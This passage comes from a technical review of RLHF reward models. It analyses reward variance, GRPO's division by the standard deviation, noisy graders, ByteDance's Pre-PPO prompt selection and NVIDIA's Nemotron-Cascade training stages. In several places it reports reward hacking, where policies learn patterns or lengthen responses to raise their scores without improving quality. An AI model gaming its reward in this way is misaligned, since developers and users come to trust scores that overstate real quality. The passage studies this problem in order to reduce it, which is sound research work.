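Theorem 1 limits how fast a policy can improve when reward variance is low. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, proves that the expected improvement from a basic REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the training score, so the guarantee applies to true quality only if the scores are accurate. The paper's training method uses this result to choose prompts with higher variance.

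The closest follow-up on accuracy is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes some of the original team. They trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM's scores as true quality. The correlation between accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then tried a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average, since training generally makes such a response less likely. This version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

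Shang and colleagues also show that a higher variance can slow training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The reward variance is 0.32. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the variance falls to 0.04, yet the policy can learn to write the excellent response much sooner. With the correct scores, the policy first learns to write the mediocre response almost every time, so it rarely writes the excellent one and has few chances to learn from it. They prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

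They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. Giving half a point for each instruction sometimes led the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success let it learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both methods tended to work well.

Widening the spread of scores indiscriminately could make a reward model worse, because a very wide spread can also be a sign of overfitting. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trace overfitting in Bradley–Terry models to internal states whose sizes vary too much. The score comes from multiplying the internal state by a set of weights, so an unusually large state can produce an extreme score. They added a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which discourages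 extreme values. In RLOO training with 8-billion-parameter reward models, their method cut response length by 40% and raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by 7%.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) separately tests whether picking good responses predicts success in training. Three of its reward models, including an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, did about equally well at picking the best of several responses. But when they were used to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy with PPO, two of them quickly made it worse through reward hacking. This is evidence against judging a reward model by its rankings alone, although the cause was reward hacking rather than a small spread of scores.

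The experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues tested policies of about 3 billion parameters or fewer and used no human judges. Results could differ with larger policies or real human preferences.

### When the spread differs between kinds of prompt

None of these experiments compared reasoning, factual, creative and safety prompts, so any conclusion about a mixture of them is an inference. Theorem 1 uses the average variance over all the training prompts. Suppose half the prompts are maths with a variance of 0.5, and half are poetry with a variance of 0.005. The average is about 0.25, which makes the minimum time 1.26 times as long as for maths alone, compared with 4.6 times as long for poetry alone. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the policy will learn poetry slowly in the mixture, because the maths prompts keep the average high.

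*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* points out that prompts with a small spread of scores contribute negligibly to the update compared with other prompts, even with Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam scales the whole update according to recent gradients, so it enlarges or shrinks the maths and poetry contributions together, and maths still dominates.

Multiplying every score by the same number has the same limitation. Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change the trends. They warn that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. GRPO adjusts the scores for each prompt separately, but that can amplify noise too.

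How much poetry suffers depends on what the policy can carry over from maths. In a tabular policy nothing carries over, and the minimum time for poetry would be ten times that for maths. A real language model shares its parameters across all prompts, so training on maths will also change its poems, for better or worse. In the Pythia experiment, the compressed half of the prompts came from the same dataset as the other half, so the policy could probably apply much of what it learned from one to the other. If the compressed half had been all poetry and the rest all maths, less would have carried over, and the loss on the compressed prompts would probably have been greater.

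## What happens when small score differences are rescaled

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so a poetry prompt with narrow scores produces as large an update as a maths prompt with wide ones. Whether the policy then learns more about poetry depends on how much of the narrow spread reflects real differences in quality. The division enlarges correct differences and errors by the same factor, and it never changes the order of the responses.

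If the scores contain no errors, dividing them by their standard deviation recovers what compression lost. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the compressed ArmoRM scores still ranked every response correctly. Dividing would restore the gaps between them, apart from a small effect of the constant in the denominator, and the KL penalty would no longer overwhelm them. But a real reward model makes errors, and these don't necessarily shrink when the gaps do.

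### Four responses with noisy scores

Suppose that each response in the earlier four-response example gets an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the gap between two responses then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1 = 0.14. With the good scores, neighbours are 1 point apart and almost never change places. With the compressed scores, they are only 0.1 apart, and

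chance of the wrong order = Φ(−0.1 / 0.14) = 24%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The best response, A, still gets the highest score 72% of the time.

The table adds a third case, in which all four responses are equally good. Noise adds an average of 0.0075 to each group's variance. The typical advantage is the root mean square of the advantages.

| | Good scores | Compressed scores | Equal quality |
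|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the wrong order | Almost never | 24% | No right order |
| Share of variance due to noise | 0.6% | 38% | 100% |
| Typical RLOO advantage | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Typical GRPO advantage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the most worrying. Suppose the policy answers the rainbow question with "red", "green", "violet" and "blue", and the reward model scores these correct answers 3.10, 3.02, 2.95 and 2.93. RLOO gives them advantages of 0.13, 0.03, −0.07 and −0.09, but GRPO gives them 1.50, 0.30, −0.75 and −1.05. With GRPO, "red" gets a larger advantage for scoring slightly higher by chance than A got for being the best response.

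Once trained, a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so such errors don't cancel out when a response is repeated. "Red" gets the same advantage each time the policy writes it, and this pushes the policy towards a single answer. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so their errors have more chance to cancel.

The division leaves the signal-to-noise ratio within each prompt unchanged, but it changes how much each prompt counts. If a batch contains a maths prompt with the good scores and a poetry prompt with the compressed ones, both add the same amount of noise variance under RLOO, while under GRPO the poetry prompt adds about 98% of the total. GRPO also pushes the policy much harder towards the higher-scoring poems, which helps only if those are usually the better ones.

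### Training with and without the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse this trade-off by treating each score as true utility plus noise. If the noise has variance τ², then

variance of the scores ≈ variance of true utility + τ².

After the division, every prompt contributes the same total variance to the update, whichever term that variance came from. The paper concludes that dividing helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

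They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt and scores from the reward model Athene-RM-8B. They also trained versions that multiply each score by a measure of how much the response differs from the rest of its group. One measure counts four-token sequences that appear in no other response. The other uses a classifier that detects whether two responses mean the same thing. They call this second measure Darling when they use it without the division.

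The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o, and the average number of distinct meanings among a model's repeated answers to the same prompt.

| Reward | Divides? | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Creative writing | Different responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| Score only | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Score only | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Score × new sequences | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
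| Score × new sequences | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Score × new meanings | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Score × new meanings (Darling) | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Dropping the division raised both the AlpacaEval result, by 3.5 to 5.3 points, and diversity in all three comparisons. Creative writing improved in two of the three, although the published intervals for 61.1 and 68.1 overlap slightly. With the score alone, training still removed most of the starting model's variety, and dropping the division recovered only 0.2 of the 3.2 different responses that GRPO had lost.

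The results fit the noise explanation but don't establish it, because Li and colleagues did not measure how noisy Athene's scores were. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates and their balance against the KL penalty, and either change could affect the results.

They report that the division made little difference on maths, where a program marks each answer right or wrong without error. This supports their account, since there was no noise to amplify. The paired web-search test by Chang and colleagues also supports it, since the marks there were noisy and dropping the division helped.

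### Widening the gaps inside the reward model

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model often gives a whole group of responses almost identical scores, especially late in training, when the policy's responses have become more alike. They try to widen the gaps between these scores before the training algorithm receives them.

Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model and keeps training a small part of the reward model alongside the policy. It uses no new human labels. In each group, the response with the highest score becomes the preferred one and the response with the lowest score becomes the rejected one. The loss is

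0.7 × Bradley–Terry loss + 0.3 × entropy of the group's scores.

To compute the entropy, they standardise the scores as GRPO does, raise e to the power of each, and rescale the results into shares that add up to one. The entropy has the same formula as in *ENCORE*. It is highest when the shares are equal, so lowering it should make the scores less equal.

The full method worked well. The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, in percent, for a policy trained with RLOO from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

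| Training | Adjusted for length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| R2M without the entropy term | 32.3 | 36.2 |
| R2M without the Bradley–Terry term | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| Complete R2M | 34.5 | 38.2 |

The entropy term accounts for about 2 of the 6 points gained on the length-adjusted measure. Huang and colleagues argue that it amplifies only real differences in quality, because it has no effect when all the scores are identical, and its effects average out to zero when the scores of equally good responses differ only through random noise.

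The first part of the argument rarely applies, because a reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score. If the scores differ at all, standardising rescales them to the same spread, however small the differences were. The good scores and the compressed scores from the four-response example both have an entropy of 1.01. The random scores for the four equally good colours have an entropy of 0.93, so by this measure they are better separated than the good scores. The paper's appendix describes the entropy approaching its maximum as the scores bunch together, but the formula gives the same entropy however much the scores are compressed, until they are exactly equal.

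The second part is true only on average. Each push still enlarges any lead a response already has, and a lead caused by a fixed error recurs whenever the same text appears. The entropy term also acts on the pattern of the scores, not their overall spread. For four responses, it is lowest (0.79) when one stands out and the other three tie, which would be the wrong pattern for four correct colours.

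Better ranking is a more likely explanation for R2M's gains than wider score gaps. GRPO's division cancels any overall widening of the scores, so if wider gaps were the main benefit, R2M should help RLOO much more than GRPO. But the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate rose by 6.1 points with either algorithm, and a smaller Qwen policy's rose by 2.9 points with RLOO and 3.1 with GRPO. Ranking did improve in the Llama runs, where the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, although this result is for the complete method and doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy term.

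### A grader no better than chance

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how much GRPO can learn from a grader that marks each response right or wrong but makes mistakes. They use the measure

J = share of correct responses marked right − share of wrong responses marked right.

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. A grader that favours wrong responses has a negative J. The average mark for correct responses exceeds the average for wrong ones by exactly J. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both and divides by the standard deviation σ of the marks, so

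average advantage if correct − average advantage if wrong = J / σ.

Suppose half the policy's responses are correct. A grader that accepts 55% of the correct responses and 45% of the wrong ones has a J of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5, which gives an advantage gap of 0.2. A stricter grader that accepts 11% and 1% also has a J of 0.1, but its σ is only 0.24, so the gap rises to 0.42. If a grader accepts 1% of both, σ falls to 0.1, but the gap is zero because J is zero. Individual advantages are still large whenever a group contains both accepted and rejected responses, but they push the policy in random directions.

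To test the formula, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped the results of the code tests at random to produce different values of J and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong marked right | Correct marked wrong | Problems solved after training |
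|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

With J at zero, the model learned almost nothing from two full passes through the data. With J slightly negative, it lost nearly all its ability. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, marking wrong programs right did more damage than marking correct ones wrong, so the kind of mistake also matters.

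The same reasoning applies to a reward model that compares two responses. For a group of two, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the gap between the scores. If the reward model ranks a share a of pairs correctly, the better response gets an average advantage of

a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1) = 2a − 1.

The next table applies this to accuracies from earlier sections.

| Pairs and reward model | Accuracy | Average advantage of the better response |
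|---|---|---|
| One safe and one unsafe response, Meta's safety model | 94.3% | 0.89 |
| Right and wrong maths solutions, Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 0.58 |
| Right and wrong graduate science answers, Athene-RM-70B | 59% | 0.18 |
| Two safe responses, Meta's safety model | 56.9% | 0.14 |
| Creative writing, average of single-score models | 52.7% | 0.05 |

Every row produces full-size updates, but some are much more useful than others. If the model had the same thing to learn from every pair of one type, the average update would match its random scatter after about 2 pairs for maths and about 340 for creative writing. These accuracies come from different reward models and from responses written in advance, so they are only a rough guide to a training run.

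More training can make up for some noise. Rad and colleagues predict that any grader with a J above zero eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect one, only more slowly. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and the prediction assumes no KL penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy. In its formula, a policy that starts at 50% accuracy with a β of 2 ends at 76% with a perfect grader. It ends at 62% if the grader marks as correct 75% of the correct responses and 25% of the wrong ones.

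El Mansouri and colleagues estimate a reward model's error rates and use them to correct the update. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on code.

### How noisy real scores are

The four-response example assumed a noise of 0.1. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show that the scores of real reward models can depend heavily on chance. They trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B-IT on the same preferences with the same settings. The models' scores for one response, a correct answer about who created Superman, varied widely.

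That variation can't be used directly as the noise in a group, because some or all of it may come from prompt offsets that differ between models. Suppose three such models score two responses as follows.

| | First response | Second response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −0.1 |

Across prompts, the first response's scores have a standard deviation of 3, but the gaps between two responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of only 0.15. RLOO and GRPO use only these gaps, so the relevant noise is 0.15 / √2 = 0.11 per response. Measuring it takes at least two responses per prompt, to separate it from the variation between prompts. Comparing reward models also requires putting their scores on a common scale, since one model's gaps may all be twice as wide as another's.

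Even then, comparing identically trained models would reveal only the errors that differ between them. If all ten had learned to favour long responses, their scores would be similar and the comparison would miss the error.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses gives a rough estimate that includes both kinds of error. If true and measured gaps follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then

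accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π.

The most accurate reward model that Razin and colleagues trained correctly ranked 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, which implies a ρ of 0.48. Squaring ρ gives the share of the variance in the model's score gaps that tracked true quality, which is 23%. The least accurate model ranked 58.7% of pairs correctly, which gives a share of 7%. By this estimate, noise made up 77% of the variance for the first model and 93% for the second, compared with 38% for the compressed scores in the four-response example.

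### When to divide

Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the scores for some prompts are close together but still rank the responses reliably. This can happen when two reward models use different scales, or when one reward model ranks responses correctly but with small gaps between the scores. Dividing lets the policy learn from prompts that would have little effect under RLOO. It does harm when the scores are close because the responses are equally good, or because the reward model can't rank them reliably. Converting scores to ranks carries the same risk.

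A developer can't tell from the standard deviation alone which case applies, so they need to know how often the reward model ranks close pairs correctly on each type of prompt, preferably measured on the policy's own responses.

One possible compromise is to increase the constant that programmers already add to the denominator until it is about as large as the noise. With a constant of 0.1, A's advantage would fall only from 1.34 to 1.23 under the good scores, and would be 0.71 under the compressed scores. The advantage of "red" over the other correct colours would fall from 1.50 to 0.60. The right constant depends on the reward model and perhaps on the type of prompt, so it would need testing.

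Banerjee and colleagues adjust for the noise instead of the total spread. Their method strengthens the KL penalty on responses whose scores vary more between reward models. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies this way and 80 with ordinary PPO, using the ten reward models' average score and a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. Ordinary PPO left 29% of its policies worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% for their method, and average quality was about the same. But they calculate the variance separately for each response, so it includes the harmless offsets between models. The policy would therefore learn less than it could on prompts where the models disagree only about the general level of the scores.

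## Adding millions of prompts at ByteDance and selecting them by score

Rescaling the scores doesn't help on a prompt where the reward model scores the worse response higher. A developer can leave such prompts out of training, but first has to find them. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe trying to do this at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Adding about five million prompts to their training set of one million had not improved the policy.

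The ByteDance researchers trained policies of two sizes, with about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. The original prompts came from public sources and human annotators, and the new ones came mainly from open-source collections. Both sets included maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing.

### Comparing each response with a reference

Shen and colleagues trained the policies with PPO, using rewards from two sources. Verifiers checked responses to some reasoning tasks, for example by running code. On other prompts, a generative reward model compared the policy's response with a reference response and gave a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good.

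| Source of the reward | What it checks the response against | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Unit tests or another direct check | Coding |
| Generative reward model, known answer | A correct answer | Maths, logic |
| Generative reward model, no known answer | The best of several earlier responses | Creative writing, role-play |

For the last group, the policy generated several responses before reinforcement learning began, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model picked the best one as the reference. A story's score therefore depended on two learned models, one that chose the reference and one that compared the story with it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a generative reward model compares responses with a fixed reference.

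### Six million prompts and no gain

The first run used all the prompts, about six million. (The text twice gives the number of new prompts as five million, but one figure caption gives it as six million.) The overall test score peaked at 37.7 around step 3,500 and then declined. That peak was the same as the smaller policy's score after training on the original million prompts.

The new prompts raised scores on logic, science and maths, coding, and knowledge by less than a point each, but lowered the score on unfamiliar kinds of task by 1.5 points. Coding improved throughout the run. The paper contradicts itself about maths, which rises and then falls in one passage but improves steadily in another. It also doesn't report how many prompts each step used, so it isn't clear how many of the six million the policy had been trained on when its performance peaked.

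### High scores for worse responses

About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5 with both sizes of policy. Taken at face value, those scores mean the policy's answers were better than the references, although the references were supposed to be correct answers or the best of several attempts.

When Shen and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, many were worse than the references. The policy had learned to include patterns that raised the score without improving the response. This reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores. They don't report how many responses they read or what share of them were worse.

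This is a different fault from score compression. Suppose the policy writes two stories. Both are worse than the reference, but the first is better than the second. Two reward models score them as follows.

| | Better story | Worse story | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed but correct | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03, −0.03 | 1, −1 |
| Hacked | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.30, 0.30 | −1, 1 |

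With the compressed scores, RLOO moves the policy slowly towards the better story, and GRPO's division speeds this up. With the hacked scores, both algorithms move the policy towards the worse story, and RLOO's push is ten times as strong as it was with the compressed scores.

A hacked response does harm when it outscores an honest response to the same prompt. A high score is not harmful in itself, because an error shared by every response to a prompt is only a prompt offset. Shen and colleagues report a link between high scores and hacking, but not how often hacked responses outscored honest ones to the same prompt. The falling test scores suggest that this happened often.

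### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Their remedy, which they call Pre-PPO, selects prompts in four steps:

1. Use the generative reward model to score the policy's responses to the new prompts.
2. Normalise the scores within each task domain, such as maths or creative writing.
3. Keep the 10% of prompts with the lowest normalised scores, or about 500,000 of the five million.
4. Add these to the original million and train the policy again from the start.

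Shen and colleagues expect the low-scoring prompts to be harder for the policy to learn from and less open to hacking.

The second step is necessary because the domains have different score distributions. A policy can't improve much on a correct answer to a maths problem, but it can easily write a story that the judge rates above one of the policy's earlier attempts. Suppose half the prompts are maths, with an average score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and half are creative writing, with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores follow bell curves, the lowest tenth overall lies below 0.47. That includes a fifth of the maths prompts and almost none of the writing prompts, so the selection would be nearly all maths.

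The paper doesn't give its formula for normalising, but the usual one subtracts the domain's average and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, the cut-offs would then be 0.42 for maths and 0.74 for writing, and the selection would contain a tenth of the prompts in each domain. Unlike GRPO's division, this step changes which prompts the policy trains on but not the scores used in training.

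Normalising can let hackable prompts into the selection if the reward model is easy to hack throughout a domain. In this example, a writing prompt with a score of 0.73 would be selected, even though that score means the judge clearly preferred the policy's response to the reference. The policy may have earned that score by hacking too.

A low score can also mean that the reward model has misjudged good responses. If the reference answer to a maths problem is wrong, correct responses will score low, and Pre-PPO will tend to keep the problem. If 2% of the new prompts had wrong references and all of them fell in the lowest-scoring tenth, they would make up 20% of the selected prompts, and training on them would teach the policy to give wrong answers. Shen and colleagues don't report checking the selected prompts for such errors.

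Another ByteDance paper, *Seed1.5-Thinking* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), describes one way to catch them. Strong models answered each science or maths problem several times. If their answers agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, human experts checked the reference.

### Coding first, then maths, then everything

Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training. They started with coding prompts only, because unit tests are harder to hack than the comparisons used for maths. They then gradually added maths prompts and finally trained on the full mixture.

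They chose to train on code and maths first after comparing how long the policy kept improving under each source of reward. On tasks with verifiers, test scores rose throughout training. On tasks where the generative reward model had a known answer, they rose until about step 2,800. Where it had no known answer, they rose only until about step 2,100 and then declined. This order would let the policy improve on code and maths before reward hacking damaged its performance on the other tasks.

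Each source of reward scored different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the source's effect. Creative writing might peak earlier than coding under any reward. A fairer test would train on the same maths problems three times, once with each kind of reward.

### Results for both sizes of policy

The table shows how many points the policies gained over policies trained by PPO on the original million prompts. The second test is harder than the first but shares some prompts with it. The last column shows the effect of Pre-PPO without the change in training order. The gains are differences between published scores.

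| Skill | 25B, first test | 25B, harder test | 150B, first test | 150B, harder test | 150B, harder test, Pre-PPO only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | +2.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Instruction following | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Science and maths | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.9 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| Coding | +2.4 | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.2 | +1.0 |
| Language processing | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
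| Knowledge | +0.5 | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Understanding context | −0.9 | +0.6 | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | +3.1 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Overall | +1.1 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.1 |

The overall gains are small but consistent. Logical reasoning, science and maths, coding, and unfamiliar tasks improved in every comparison, while the other skills sometimes got worse. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, up to step 4,000, and used the first test to choose the best one for each method. With up to 40 checkpoints to choose from, each chosen checkpoint's score on that test is probably partly luck.

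The automatic tests have no category for creative writing, but people judged it in a separate evaluation of the 150-billion-parameter policies. The creative writing score rose from 52.1 to 54.6 (p = 0.09, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good). The overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01). Among the skills, only the gain in science and maths, from 76.7 to 80.6, was statistically significant at the 5% level. The annotators also noticed that code written by the new policy displayed incorrectly more often.

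### What each change contributed

For the larger policy, Pre-PPO alone produced 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained on the harder test. Starting training with coding and maths added the other 0.3. It raised coding by a further 1.2 points and science and maths by 1.1, but lowered the score on unfamiliar tasks by 0.8.

Shen and colleagues also tested each change separately on the smaller policy. With Pre-PPO, the policy did about as well as the baseline for the first 2,000 steps, then kept improving until step 4,000 while the baseline levelled off. When it trained on coding and maths first, the policy passed the baseline's best coding score within 1,000 steps. This is partly expected, because it had spent those early steps mostly on coding.

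Keeping the lowest-scoring 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping the lowest-scoring 10%. Shen and colleagues conclude that good training prompts are scarce. But the larger selections contained more prompts as well as higher-scoring ones, and either difference could have caused the decline. The paper reports no run with a random 10% of the new prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing low scores.

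Apart from any effect on hacking, low-scoring prompts might also help because the judge's scores bunch together less on them. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, two responses that are 0 and 1 points better than the reference score 0.50 and 0.73. Two responses that are 3 and 4 points better score 0.95 and 0.98, a gap only an eighth as wide for the same difference in quality. Pre-PPO removes many prompts where this compression would be worst. Shen and colleagues don't report the reward variance on the prompts they kept and removed, so we can't tell from their results how much this mattered.

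To save compute, the team selected the prompts using only the smaller policy and used the same selection for the larger one. The larger policy still improved, so the scores must reflect something about the prompts that matters to both. But a prompt that is hard for a 25-billion-parameter policy may be easy for a 150-billion-parameter one, so a separate selection for the larger policy might have worked better.

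### Fine and coarse differences between responses

Shen and colleagues then asked which source of reward could detect small differences between responses. They measured the difference between two responses by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Changing "£80" to "£84" takes one replacement, while turning one poem into another may take hundreds of edits.

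For each prompt, they sampled five responses and recorded the largest edit distance between any two. They grouped the prompts by this distance and compared the scores in each group. When the responses were similar, verifiers produced the largest differences in score, followed by the generative reward model with a known answer. Without a known answer, the generative reward model gave similar responses almost the same score, and its score differences grew as the responses became less alike.

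A genetics problem in the paper's appendix shows how small an important difference can be. In the problem, only the long-winged fruit flies of one generation mate. The baseline policy worked out the eye colours correctly but mistakenly included short-winged flies in the mating, so it predicted equal numbers of long-winged and short-winged offspring instead of twice as many long-winged as short-winged. A reward model with the right ratio as its reference can catch this mistake by comparing the final answers, even if the rest of the solution is convincing.

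Of the study's results, these come closest to measuring how score spread varies by type of prompt, but they don't prove that the scores for creative writing are compressed. Small score differences between similar stories may be right, because changing one word usually makes little difference to a story's quality, while changing one digit can make a correct program fail. The study doesn't compare these score differences with people's ratings. Edit distance also tends to grow with length, and Shen and colleagues call it a coarse measure.

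Pre-PPO also removed prompts that could have been useful. It tended to remove maths and logic prompts whose responses differed only slightly, because these scored high, and creative writing and role-play prompts whose responses differed widely. When the team put the maths and logic prompts back, overall performance improved slightly. They infer that learning coarse differences in creative writing and role-play caused the damage, and that learning these too early makes fine differences harder to learn later.

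The ByteDance researchers have not tested this explanation directly. To do so, they would have to sort the prompts by edit distance and train on those with small distances first, and they say that calculating the distances would take too much compute for routine use. Their evidence comes from training on coding and maths first, which also changes the subject matter and the source of the reward.

The policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, normally falls during RLHF. Compared with the baseline, the new method kept entropy higher on creative writing and role-play and lowered it further on maths and coding. This fits the idea that the policy learned less from the hackable writing prompts, though higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean better or more original stories.

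### Later use and an independent test of the order

Shen and colleagues published the study at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. No independent team appears to have repeated the prompt selection. The evaluation sets are ByteDance's own. In November 2025, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed no linked models or datasets.

ByteDance used a related method for *Seed1.5-Thinking*, which cites the study. Among prompts without checkable answers, the team removed those whose scores had risen by more than a set amount during an earlier model's training. Pre-PPO instead selects prompts by the score itself. The team reports, without giving figures, that training too hard on the removed prompts made the policy stop exploring too soon and perform worse.

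The same team also removed prompts on which several responses had nearly the same score. The theorem by Razin and colleagues supports this, since the policy learns little from such prompts. But if a reward model scores poetry within a narrow range, the filter would remove poetry prompts that the policy could have learned from with a better reward model.

For the remaining prompts, the team followed *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) and used a generative reward model that compares two responses directly. The team found that this made training on a mixture of prompts more stable, possibly because the model gave fewer extreme scores, which kept its scores closer to the range of the verifiers' scores.

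The training order has better independent support. In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on coding, maths, general questions and creative writing. Responses to the first three were checked with programs or answer keys, and a language model judged the writing by comparing pairs of responses. The table compares training on the tasks in that order with training on all four mixed together.

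| Task | Starting model | All tasks mixed | Coding first, writing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29.6 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Maths | 55.5 | 54.8 | 60.4 |
| General questions | 41.5 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Creative writing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 84.2 |

The ordered training did better on all four tasks. Li and colleagues chose the order by measuring how training on each task changed the test scores on the others, so the comparison somewhat favours that order. Their policy was also much smaller than ByteDance's, and its training ended with writing alone instead of a mixture of tasks.

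Li and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They found that training on creative writing raised the policy's entropy on every task, while training on maths and coding lowered it. To imitate training on writing first, they trained the starting model on general questions while making its word choices more random. It reached 13.9% accuracy on those questions, compared with 51.4% after training at the normal setting. Starting with writing could therefore harm later training on factual questions even if the reward model scored every story correctly.

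## Dividing prompts between reward models and automatic checks

ByteDance trained on verifiers' results before relying on its generative reward model for stories. NVIDIA started with a reward model and moved to verifiers later when it trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It gave the reward model no maths or competitive programming to score.

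### NVIDIA's five stages

After supervised fine-tuning, each policy went through five stages of reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Stage | Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | General requests | A 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model |
| Instruction following | Requests with a checkable rule | Programs, combined with the reward model for some policies |
| Maths | Problems with a short final answer | A program that compares answers |
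| Coding | Competition problems | Unit tests |
| Software repair | Bugs in existing projects | Mainly a language model that compares the fix with a human one |

Wang and colleagues trained the reward model on 82,000 preference pairs and used a subset of the same prompts for RLHF. They found that unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the reward model gave them misleading scores. They left maths and competitive programming prompts out of RLHF because the verifiers in later stages might score them more reliably. In an early experiment, including maths prompts in RLHF lowered the policy's result by 2% on AIME25, 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition.

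That experiment is weak evidence. The paper describes it in one sentence and reports no repeat runs, and 2% of 30 problems is less than one problem. RewardBench scores would have been little help in predicting the loss, since even NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked 95.6% of the benchmark's reasoning pairs correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter one ranked 98.4%.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes. The smallest reward model raised scores on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, partly by making responses longer, and much of the gain disappeared when the scores were adjusted for style. With the largest reward model, response length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on AIME25, a maths test, was about 3% higher. These runs followed the RLHF recipe that excludes maths, so a poor reward model can apparently damage a policy's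 maths even when it scores no maths prompts.

Training with the smallest reward model also collapsed early. Changing how the loss averaged over tokens and squeezing each group's normalised scores into the range from −1 to 1 extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Training with the largest reward model needed neither change.

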